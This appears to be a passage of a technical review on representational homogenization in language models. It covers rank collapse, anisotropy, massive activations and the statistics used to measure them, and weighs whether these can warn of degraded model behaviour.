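# Representational homogenization as a warning sign of degraded model behaviour

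## What it means for representations to become alike, and how it is measured

Representational homogenization is a change in a neural network in which internal vectors that used to differ become alike or crowd into a few of the available directions. The term covers three phenomena that researchers mostly study separately. In rank collapse, the vectors for the words of a single text become nearly identical, or proportional to one another, as they pass through the network. Anisotropy is an uneven use of directions, which often means that unrelated words have vectors pointing roughly the same way. Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers, when the vectors for each class's examples converge on a single point and the class averages spread out evenly.

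Homogenization could be useful for monitoring. Anyone who trains or runs an open language model can record its internal vectors with little compute and no human labels. If homogenization reliably accompanied bad behaviour, such as looping on one phrase or inventing facts, a statistic computed from those vectors could help detect the problem before anyone ran a full evaluation. Whether it can is harder to settle than it looks, partly because "collapse" refers to several different measurements, some of which can move in opposite directions in the same model.

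### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small openly available model, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in that model, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block adds a weighted mix of information from the earlier tokens to each token's vector. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately.

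Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step that most major models repeat as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector entering block $i$, "norm" rescales it to a standard length, and $F_i$ is the block's computation. The plus sign is the residual connection. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so whatever an early block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one of these tokens and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again.

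A hidden state is the vector a network computes for a token at a given layer. To measure homogenization, researchers stack many hidden states as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and summarise how varied the rows are. Most of the confusion in the field comes from the choice of which hidden states to include and which summary formula to use.

### What someone compared with what

If the rows are the tokens of a single text, the result measures how distinct those tokens remain at a given layer. Rank collapse concerns this matrix. If each row is a different text, the result measures how well the network keeps different inputs apart. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes both, calling them prompt entropy and dataset entropy. For dataset entropy, it averages each text's token vectors into one row. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*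 (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also compares texts, but it represents each text by the last-layer hidden state of its final token, because the model computes its next prediction directly from that state.

Diversity within texts can be low while diversity between them is high. If all the tokens of each text converged on one point, and that point differed from text to text, prompt entropy would be at its minimum but the texts would still be perfectly distinguishable. However, Skean and colleagues derive that, under certain conditions, heavy compression within texts limits how fast diversity between texts can grow. A common shortcut is to pool the tokens of many texts in one matrix, but this mixes the two comparisons, so one cannot tell from the resulting number alone whether the similarity lies within texts or between them.

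*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes neural collapse as a regime in which variability within each class shrinks and the class means approach a simplex, an arrangement in which every point is equally far from all the others. Rows become identical within a class and as different as possible between classes. A statistic that ignores class labels cannot detect this pattern. For a classifier with ten equally common classes in perfect neural collapse, the variance fills exactly nine directions, however wide the layer is. A count of directions would therefore look alarmingly low even though the network separates its classes perfectly.

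Another comparison follows a single generation step by step, using the most recently generated tokens as rows. Liu and colleagues separate the prompt, the early and late parts of the response, and any written-out reasoning, because training on long reasoning may leave the prompt's hidden states varied while those of the late reasoning become uniform. Cause and effect are hard to separate here. If a model writes the same phrase forty times, the hidden states for those repetitions will resemble each other simply because the text is the same.

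The last comparison is between several answers to one question. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers, take the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token, and measure the spread of the ten vectors. The mathematics is the same as in the other comparisons, but each row is now the vector for one answer. Low spread means that the answers agree in meaning. The researchers interpret this as confidence and treat high spread as a sign of hallucination. Homogeneity is therefore expected to accompany correct answers here, the reverse of what the word "collapse" suggests.

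### The formulas

Start with the matrix $Z$ of $N$ hidden states, each with $d$ coordinates. Subtracting the average row from every row centres the data. The covariance matrix of the centred data has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. Dividing by their sum gives shares $q_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ that add up to one. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

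$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ when the variance is spread evenly across all $d$ directions. Between these extremes, it is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance.

RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed for judging image models without labels, applies the same formula to the singular values $\sigma_k$ of $Z$ itself:

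$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The original formula adds a tiny constant to each $p_k$ for numerical stability. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots gives weak directions more relative weight, so RankMe on centred data never falls below the effective rank. Garrido and colleagues, however, did not centre their data. They advised using RankMe only to compare different runs of one training method, since rank is not the only thing that affects performance.

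The participation ratio goes the other way and gives weak directions less weight:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the participation ratio is exactly $D$ when $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and that adding one very small eigenvalue barely changes it.

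The three statistics can respond very differently to the same change. Suppose four directions have variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy of the shares is about 0.168, so the effective rank is about 1.18. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 1.06. For RankMe on centred data, the square roots of the shares are 0.985, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.767, 0.078, 0.078 and 0.078, which gives a RankMe of about 2.23. If the three weak directions vanish, all three statistics drop to 1, but RankMe falls by 55 percent, the effective rank by 15 percent and the participation ratio by 6 percent. A study of damage to weak directions could therefore report a large collapse or almost no change, depending on the formula.

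Average cosine similarity does not count directions at all. It takes pairs of hidden states and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{average cosine similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

where the sum runs over $n$ pairs. When the pairs are random tokens from a corpus, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use this number as their definition of anisotropy. Others give that name to the share of the largest squared singular value, so "high anisotropy" can refer to either.

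### What a shared mean does

Cosine similarity depends heavily on where the data sit relative to the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), so centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. This example is extreme because two centred vectors always have a cosine of −1, but with many vectors centring still pulls the average towards zero. For vectors of length one, the average cosine over all pairs (including each vector paired with itself) equals the squared length of the mean vector. A high average therefore shows that the hidden states share a large common component, but the rest of each vector may still distinguish them.

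In real models, the common component can be concentrated in very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine into the contributions of single coordinates. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average cosine between random token pairs was 0.885, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 76 percent of it. In a late layer of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99 percent. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions and correct for them by standardising, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues report average cosine both before and after centring for a similar reason. A raw average cosine on its own is therefore weak evidence that representations have become alike.

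The effective rank and the participation ratio are usually computed from the covariance, which excludes the mean. RankMe as originally defined includes the mean, so a change in the mean alone can change RankMe without changing the effective rank.

### One name for two statistics

The label "RankMe" does not always refer to the formula above. Li and colleagues define RankMe on the eigenvalues of the covariance, which makes it the effective rank, while Wang, Wei and colleagues define "effective rank" on singular values, which makes it RankMe. Both formulas follow from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007), which defined the quantity for the singular values of any matrix. That definition gives the effective rank when applied to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, and RankMe when applied to the matrix of hidden states. Roy and Vetterli illustrated it with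 a covariance matrix for two strongly correlated components, which has rank two but an effective rank only slightly above one.

A "RankMe" of 100 may therefore describe very different representations in different papers. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) uses "effective rank" for the eigenvalue version and "RankMe" for the singular-value version, which is the clearer convention.

Sample size adds a separate problem. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio comes out too low on small samples. Under simplifying assumptions (large samples and vectors of similar length, among others) the reciprocals add up:

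$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

where $P$ is the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of recorded coordinates. Someone who records every coordinate can set the $Q$ term aside. A representation with a true value of 200 would then measure about 112 on 256 inputs and about 196 on 10,000. Noise pushes the other way, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out: when each row is an average over a limited number of contexts, the estimation error spreads over all directions and inflates the count. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model survive these biases fairly well if the same texts serve every time. Comparisons of absolute values across papers mostly don't.

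### An undamaged model that looks collapsed

Wang made the most direct check of how the statistics behave on a healthy model. He ran 256 texts through Qwen3-0.6B as released and pooled the hidden states of about 31,000 tokens. He computed the statistics at the middle layer (14 of 28) and the last layer, first on the raw hidden states and then after rescaling every token's vector to the same length.

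| Layer | Tokens rescaled | Share of variance in the strongest direction | Effective rank (of 1,024) | RankMe, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | no | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 | yes | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| last | no | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| last | yes | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

Measured by the effective rank in the first row, a working model uses one direction out of 1,024 at its midpoint. That value can barely change. If one direction holds 99.5 percent of the variance and the other 0.5 percent is spread evenly over the remaining 1,023, the effective rank is still only about 1.07. The same distribution of variance would give a centred RankMe of about 227, compared with the 121 that Wang measured on centred data. RankMe can therefore still change when the weak directions do, while the effective rank of the raw states stays near its minimum whether or not the model is healthy.

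The cause is a handful of extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states take values thousands of times larger than the rest. They loosely define a massive activation as a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden states. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Short inputs with about 40,000 values per layer contained at most four massive activations in this model. Massive activations occur in fixed coordinates, usually on the first token and in some models also on punctuation or words like "and" and "of".

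Residual connections explain why they last. In Qwen3-4B, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the jump to a single layer, the seventh, where the rescaling step and the feed-forward block together enlarge the first token's vector several hundred times. Later layers carry the enlarged vector along, and its direction hardly depends on the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same course in larger models of the family: in Qwen3-8B the values appear at block 14 of 72, which is again the seventh layer, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. That fits Wang's table, where only the middle layer looks collapsed. (The model also applies its own rescaling before the last-layer states that he measured, which is why a second rescaling changed so little there.)

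Researchers still disagree about how the feed-forward block produces the jump. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' explanation relies on the block's gating function passing its input through almost unchanged, but *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens in only a small number of models. The dispute matters little for measurement, since both papers report that the values arise in a feed-forward block and persist through the residual connections.

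*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that one long vector can make the whole matrix of a text's hidden states look one-dimensional. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. The squared singular values sum to $M + R$, and the largest is at least $M + \alpha R$. Suppose the first token's hidden state is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others. Then $M$ is ten times $R$, and one direction accounts for at least about 91 percent of the total, however varied the other hidden states are and even if they are all perpendicular to the first.

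Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by removing what the first feed-forward block in LLaMA3-8B adds to the first token. The massive activation did not form, and the entropy of the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to the usual 0.02.

Centring does not help in a pooled matrix such as Wang's. If the first token of each text carries the spike, as in Qwen3-4B, then 256 of his 31,000 rows lie very far from the others, and the mean falls close to the ordinary rows. A spike about 150 times as long as the typical spread of the ordinary tokens would account for 99.5 percent of the variance. Rescaling each token works because it gives those 256 rows no more weight than any others. It also discards the information in the tokens' lengths, so the result measures something slightly different, the variety of directions among tokens regardless of their size.

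These effects do not make massive activations a symptom of damage. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent, but setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. The trained model therefore depends on these values as constants. Models may not need them in principle, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models without them, with no loss in language modelling performance. But in the models people use, raw middle-layer states normally have a very low effective rank.

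Wang's audit covers one small model, but the arithmetic holds for any matrix with such a lopsided spectrum, and massive activations are common across model families. A claim of collapse based on raw middle-layer covariance therefore deserves suspicion unless its source explains how it handled these activations.

### The behaviours at issue

Representations are compared with the model's behaviour, such as mode collapse or repetition. In mode collapse, a generative model keeps producing a few of its many possible outputs. For example, if a thousand users ask it for a joke, it mostly tells the same five. (Model collapse is a separate term for the decline of models trained repeatedly on text that other models generated.) Repetition occurs within a single output, when the model writes the same words or sentences again and again.

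Loss of output diversity is the degree to which a model's repeated answers to the same prompt become more similar, in wording or meaning, after a change such as fine-tuning. It is not always a fault. Ten identical correct answers to an arithmetic question are desirable, but ten identical answers to a request for story ideas are a failure.

Unreliable answers are wrong answers, including hallucinations, which Wang, Wei and colleagues describe as fluent and plausible but factually incorrect. How a study decides that an answer is wrong matters as much as how it measures the geometry of representations. Wang, Wei and colleagues compare the wording of each answer with a reference answer and count it as a hallucination if the overlap score falls below 0.5, so a right answer in unusual words can be misclassified.

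These behaviours can occur separately. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, or give ten varied answers of which nine are wrong. A vector statistic that tracks one of the four behaviours may be useless for the others.

### What a warning sign has to do

A useful alarm needs more than a correlation between vectors and behaviour. The statistic should change when behaviour gets worse and stay the same when a model only specialises or adopts a new format. It also has to move in a known direction. Rank rose in one of Wang's damage experiments, although the usual assumption, inherited from image models, is that it falls as representations degrade. An operator watching only for a fall would then mistake the worst checkpoint for the best.

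The alarm must also come early enough to act on. The natural reference point is held-out loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of training, and the alarm's lead time is how long it comes before a clear rise in that loss. Held-out loss is also easy to compute. It needs no human labels, since the next word of the text is the right answer, and it takes little extra computation once the hidden states are available. A vector statistic is therefore worth adding only if it goes off sooner or shows what kind of damage has occurred.

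Finally, a warning sign must seldom go off on healthy runs, and this must be tested on runs that were not used to set its threshold. Healthy training runs differ from one another, so a threshold tuned to avoid false alarms on two of them may well trigger one on a third. Watching more statistics makes false alarms more likely. Someone who watches five statistics for both rises and falls runs ten tests at once. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per run and the tests are independent, about 40 percent of healthy runs will set off at least one.

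## What theory predicts: rank collapse in deep attention networks

Rank collapse has the most developed theory of the three forms of homogenization. The theory covers tokens within a single text. It does not address whether two long texts can have indistinguishable representations at their last token. It starts from what an attention block computes.

### Attention as averaging

For each token, the attention block scores every token it may draw on, including itself. One learned matrix turns the token's vector into a query, another turns each scored token's vector into a key, and the score is the dot product of the query and the key. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A third learned matrix, the value matrix, transforms the scored tokens' vectors, and the block's output for the token is the weighted average of the results. Most models run several such computations,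 called heads, in parallel and add up their outputs.

An average lies between the values averaged, so mixing tends to pull tokens together. In a simple example, two tokens are the numbers 1 and 3, and the value matrix leaves them unchanged. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. The first becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and the second becomes 2.5. The gap halves from 2 to 1 while the mean stays at 2, and each further layer with the same weights halves the gap again.

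A residual connection adds each token's old value back. The tokens become 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the gap grows to 3, but the mean doubles to 4. Relative to the mean, the gap falls only from 1 to 0.75. The relative gap matters because models rescale their vectors before each block, so a gap of 3 between numbers in the thousands would have little effect.

So far the weights were fixed. In a real model they depend on the tokens, and this speeds up the collapse. The new gap is the old gap times the difference between the weights that the two tokens put on the same token, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If both tokens used the same weights, they would compute the same average and the gap would vanish in one step. As tokens grow alike, so do their queries, and therefore their weights. Suppose the difference in weights starts at 0.5 and shrinks with the square of the gap. The gap divided by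 the mean then develops like this:

| Layers | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, with residual connection | Weights that converge with the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.000000000001 |

The decay in the last column is doubly exponential: the exponent itself roughly triples at each layer.

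### The collapse theorem

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that networks made only of attention behave like the last column. They split the hidden states into a row $x$ that all tokens share and a remainder $R$ that distinguishes them. The scores are products of pairs of tokens, so expanding them gives four terms. Two of these add the same number to all of a token's scores, which the softmax ignores. Another is identical for every token and cannot make their weights differ. Only the term with $R$ on both sides can, and it is quadratic in $R$. The new remainder is roughly this difference in weights times $R$, which makes it cubic. Over $L$ layers,

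$$\|R_L\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|R_0\|^{3^L}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the length of the query and key vectors, and $\beta$ an upper limit on the size of the weights.

The theorem assumes that the network has no residual connections or feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Its bound shrinks with depth only if the weights are small and the tokens start out fairly close together, so that $4\beta H/\sqrt{d}$ times $\|R_0\|^2$ is below 1. Otherwise the bound grows with depth and guarantees nothing. Dong and colleagues still saw collapse in experiments that were far from meeting this condition.

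Feed-forward blocks slow the collapse in proportion to how strongly they can stretch differences between vectors. For residual connections, the proof shows only that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the tokens apart at any depth, which is less than people often take from it. Its example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention contributes nothing. The proof does not establish whether ordinary weights escape collapse, and Dong and colleagues left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

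They also tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. At each layer they measured the size of $R$ relative to the whole hidden-state matrix. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, both with random weights and after training. Feed-forward blocks did not seem to help, but the researchers cautioned against reading much into this because removing residual connections from a trained network gives those blocks inputs unlike any they received in training. The researchers expected slower collapse after retraining.

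In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, they trained a one-layer network to predict the next positions of two points moving along a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. When the network had neither residual connections nor a feed-forward block, the two points converged. The effect weakened as the vectors grew from 32 to 128 coordinates, and it was hardly visible at 128.

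### Why collapse blocks learning, and how far residual connections help

Query and key matrices control only the proportions in which token vectors mix. If all the vectors are identical, every mixture gives the same result, so changing the matrices has no effect. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that the gradients used to train these matrices are then zero. The proof covers untrained networks in which every token gives all tokens equal weight.

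Even partial collapse weakens the training signal for attention. In a simplified model with random, equally correlated tokens, the squared gradient of the query matrix is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between tokens. At $\rho = 0.97$, it is about a thousandth of its value for perpendicular tokens. The gradient of the value matrix grows with $\rho$, so collapse mainly stops a network from learning which tokens to attend to.

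Noci and colleagues also found that residual connections of ordinary strength only delay the collapse. Under the same assumption of equal weights, and with linear feed-forward blocks and no normalisation, their formulas give an average cosine of about 0.50 after 7 layers and 0.97 after 12 for 128 tokens that start out perpendicular. The cosine tends to 1 as depth grows. Multiplying each block's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$ before adding it back prevents the collapse, and the cosine in the same example then stays near 0.01 at any depth. The square root works because a random value matrix makes the attention output nearly perpendicular to the token's old vector. Their squared lengths therefore add, and $L$ contributions of size $1/L$ give a fixed total.

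*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) drops most of these simplifications. Its theory covers complete, untrained transformers with softmax attention, residual connections, normalisation and nonlinear feed-forward blocks, in the limit of very wide networks and very long texts. When the query and key weights are small, attention is almost uniform, and token representations collapse unless the residual connections exceed a minimum strength that depends on depth. The predicted cosine similarities between tokens closely matched measurements on an untrained BERT, and 60-layer versions that started in the collapsed regime failed to train.

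Large query and key weights cause a second failure, called entropy collapse. Each token then attends almost entirely to a few others, determined by the random initial weights. The tokens stay diverse, but the network still trains badly, even with residual connections. Monitoring only token similarity would miss this failure.

Giorlandino and Goldt also qualify the argument about gradients. In very long texts, the query and key gradients vanish at the start of training even if the tokens are distinct, but such networks can still learn. The embedding vectors receive gradients through the residual connections, and their first updates break the random structure that makes the query and key gradients vanish.

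Some direct evidence indicates that deep networks without residual connections fail to learn. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained small image classifiers of this kind from scratch. Accuracy on a ten-class task peaked at 64 percent with two layers, then fell to 49 percent with eight and to 10 percent, which is chance, with twelve. However, they did not measure rank in this experiment, and residual connections also ease training for other reasons. A new form of attention that should resist collapse did much better at four and eight layers but also fell to chance with twelve.

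### Masks and LayerNorm

The proof by Dong and colleagues assumes that every token attends to every other. Most language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) showed that masked attention still collapses if every token can attend, directly or through intermediate tokens, to one common token. Under a causal mask, this is the first token, which attends only to itself, so all the others converge to it.

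Their guaranteed rate is exponential, not doubly exponential, and they again assume a network without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Each layer multiplies the bound by $(1-\varepsilon^r)^{1/r}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest weight on any permitted link and $r$ is the number of links from the common token to the farthest token. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 0.9 when $r = 1$ and 0.995 when $r = 2$. Local attention, which restricts each token to its neighbours, needs more links and so can slow the collapse.

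Giorlandino and Goldt reach a milder conclusion for complete causal models before training. Early tokens attend to too few others for the whole text to collapse, but later tokens can collapse in long texts. An average over all positions could hide this partial collapse.

Researchers disagreed for longer about LayerNorm, the step that rescales each token's vector. Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role in rank collapse, but their algebra rescales the columns of the hidden-state matrix, which are coordinates, while LayerNorm in transformers rescales the rows, which are tokens. Wu and colleagues found that whether LayerNorm prevents collapse depends on the value matrices. If these only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still converge exponentially, given some conditions on the mask and the starting vectors. With other value matrices, the tokens can settle into stable arrangements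 of any rank from one to full, and for suitable choices typical inputs never collapse completely.

### Collapse as the text grows longer

Tokens can also become alike within one layer. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (*Mind the Gap*, 2024) call this rank collapse in width, where width is the number of tokens $T$. Their proof for a single layer covers untrained attention whose input vectors are perpendicular and of length one, so $T$ cannot exceed the number of coordinates in each vector. As $T$ grows, each token averages over more of the text, and the averages come to share a large component. The largest singular value of the matrix of attention weights tends to 1, while the others shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

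How complete the collapse looks depends on the statistic. Nait Saada and colleagues use the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They apply it to the matrix of inner products between tokens, where it tends to 1. The singular values of that matrix are the squares of the hidden states' singular values, and the stable rank squares them again, so the weak directions count for very little. In the hidden states themselves, the square of each weak singular value shrinks like $1/T$, but there are about $T$ of them, so together they keep a fixed share of the sum of squares.

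The tokens therefore do not become identical after one such layer. Their average cosine similarity tends to $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the attention weights divided by their squared mean. When $\sigma^2 = 1$, this limit is 0.5. The average tends to 1 after a second layer of the same kind, or after the first if attention is diffuse and the input tokens already share a component, as tokens in real text usually do.

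In untrained models of the BERT family, representations of ordinary sentences also collapsed as the input grew longer. Subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight removed this collapse with length and slowed the collapse with depth. Averaging causes only part of the collapse with depth, since the stable rank still fell from layer to layer when each token kept only its own vector. This happens because a long product of random matrices stretches a few directions more than the rest.

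### Why exact rank settles little

All these results use graded measures of similarity. Exact rank, the number of linearly independent rows, would be useless here because, as Nait Saada and colleagues point out, random matrices almost surely have full rank, even when their rows are nearly parallel. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) form a matrix of rank two, although their cosine similarity is 0.9999995.

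In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) uses exact rank to explain the effect of residual connections. The central theorem holds that attention with a residual connection raises the rank of almost every input of less than full rank. Cirrincione concludes from this that residual connections "generically" obstruct collapse without help from the feed-forward blocks.

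The theorem does not support that conclusion. Matrices of less than full rank form a set of measure zero, so a claim about "almost every" such matrix in this sense allows any number of exceptions. One exception is the fully collapsed state. If all tokens are identical, attention gives each the same output, adding the old vectors back leaves them identical, and the rank stays at one. Even where the rank rises, the tokens may still be as close together as the two above. Cirrincione also shows that, under mild conditions and without an added bias, LayerNorm leaves the exact rank unchanged. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm can affect how close the tokens come.

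The graded results, which are the better guide, show that residual connections greatly slow rank collapse, and that whether they prevent it depends on their strength relative to the network's depth. *Force without transmission* (2026) found the same dependence in small networks during training. Its main experiment induced collapse by weakening the residual connection.

### Partial collapse in trained models

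Complete trained models seem to show a weaker form of collapse. Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text and an image model on a standard classification task, then compared tokens within the same input. In the layers they plotted, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens was 1. Many tokens had aligned in groups, but others still differed. Averaging over all pairs would obscure this grouping.

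Their alternative form of attention carries a running average of the attention scores from layer to layer. It removed the peak at 1 and lowered GPT-2 Medium's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 19.6. The greater variety among tokens may explain the improvement, but the new design also changes the strength of the residual connection, which could explain it instead. Part of GPT-2's peak may also reflect a large shared component, as in the released model.

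Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, report a similar association in larger language models. They averaged several sets of attention scores before applying the softmax and trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch. At that size, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 47.2 to 48.9 percent. The effective rank of the attention weights was higher than in the standard model for 62 percent of the text samples in the last layer and for 93 percent in the two layers before it. A higher rank means that tokens mix in more varied proportions. However, Kobyzev and colleagues did not measure the rank of the hidden states, which residual connections can keep distinct even when the attention weights have low rank.

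### From the theorems to behaviour

Complete collapse would make the model predict the same next word at every position, because once all token representations at some layer are identical, every later block computes the same thing for each of them. This would show up immediately in held-out loss, so a separate alarm would add little. Partial collapse is harder to monitor, and the theory gives no threshold at which a working model begins to answer worse.

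Most of the theorems describe networks with random weights or missing parts, and all of them cover only a single pass through a fixed text. They do not model repetition, which develops over many passes, or output diversity, which involves several sampled answers. Only measurements on trained models can therefore establish a link between homogenization and these behaviours.

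## Surveys of trained models: anisotropy in healthy and weak models

In many trained language models, the hidden states of unrelated tokens point in similar directions. Researchers who first surveyed models for this pattern, around 2019, mostly considered it a defect. Later surveys found it in models that work well, and attempts to remove it have had mixed results.

### The representation degeneration hypothesis

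The idea that anisotropy is a defect came from research on word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in a model's input table. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer to translate English into German with weight tying, which means that the model uses the same table at the output. It scores each candidate next word by taking the dot product of that word's embedding and the final hidden state. Almost all pairs of embeddings had a positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional projection they filled a narrow cone, whereas embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, spread out around the origin. Gao and colleagues called the cone representation degeneration and argued that it makes a model less able to tell words apart.

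They traced it to rare words. Each training step raises the probability of the correct next word and lowers that of all the others. For a final hidden state $h$, the output embedding $w_k$ of word $k$ changes by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave the word, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for any other. The correct word moves towards $h$ and the others move away from it. A rare word is hardly ever correct, so nearly all its updates point away from hidden states. Suppose there are two hidden states, (2, 1) and (2, −1), and a word that never occurs has a probability of 0.01 in both cases. Its two updates add up to $\eta$ times (−0.04, 0). Every other absent word moves the same way, and the absent words end up together.

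If some direction has a negative dot product with all the hidden states, the best embedding for a word absent from the training data lies infinitely far out in such a direction. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them, does not contain the origin. They also proved that, under some smoothness conditions, the best embedding for a rare word stays close to that of an absent word. Two rare words are absent from almost the same sentences, so their embeddings should also be close to each other.

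The argument thus assumes hidden states that already lie to one side of the origin. Gao and colleagues derive this from LayerNorm, which makes the coordinates of each vector sum to zero, then multiplies coordinate $i$ by a learned number $g_i$ and adds another, $b_i$. Every resulting vector $h'$ satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{h'_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

All hidden states therefore lie on one flat surface, which passes through the origin only if the right-hand side is exactly zero. If the surface lies very close to the origin, the common push on rare words is weak. Llama and Qwen models use a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the mean nor adds $b_i$, so this step does not apply to them.

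As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. On a small Wikipedia corpus, this lowered the perplexity of a recurrent language model, an older design without attention, from 65.8 to 64.1. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. These modest gains do not prove that the cone caused the harm, since a penalty can also help by restraining a model in other ways. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, later proved that the penalty does not prevent degeneration in all conditions. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues, describes a different method, which pushes the singular values of the output embeddings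 to decay slowly.

Kawin Ethayarajh extended the diagnosis to the hidden states of the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in *How Contextual Are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). The main finding, as Rudman and Eickhoff summarise it in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), was that the average cosine similarity between random hidden states of BERT and GPT-2 approached 1. Ethayarajh interpreted this as another narrow cone. For some years afterwards, papers commonly cited this result and the earlier one together as evidence of a flaw in language models.

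### Disputed causes

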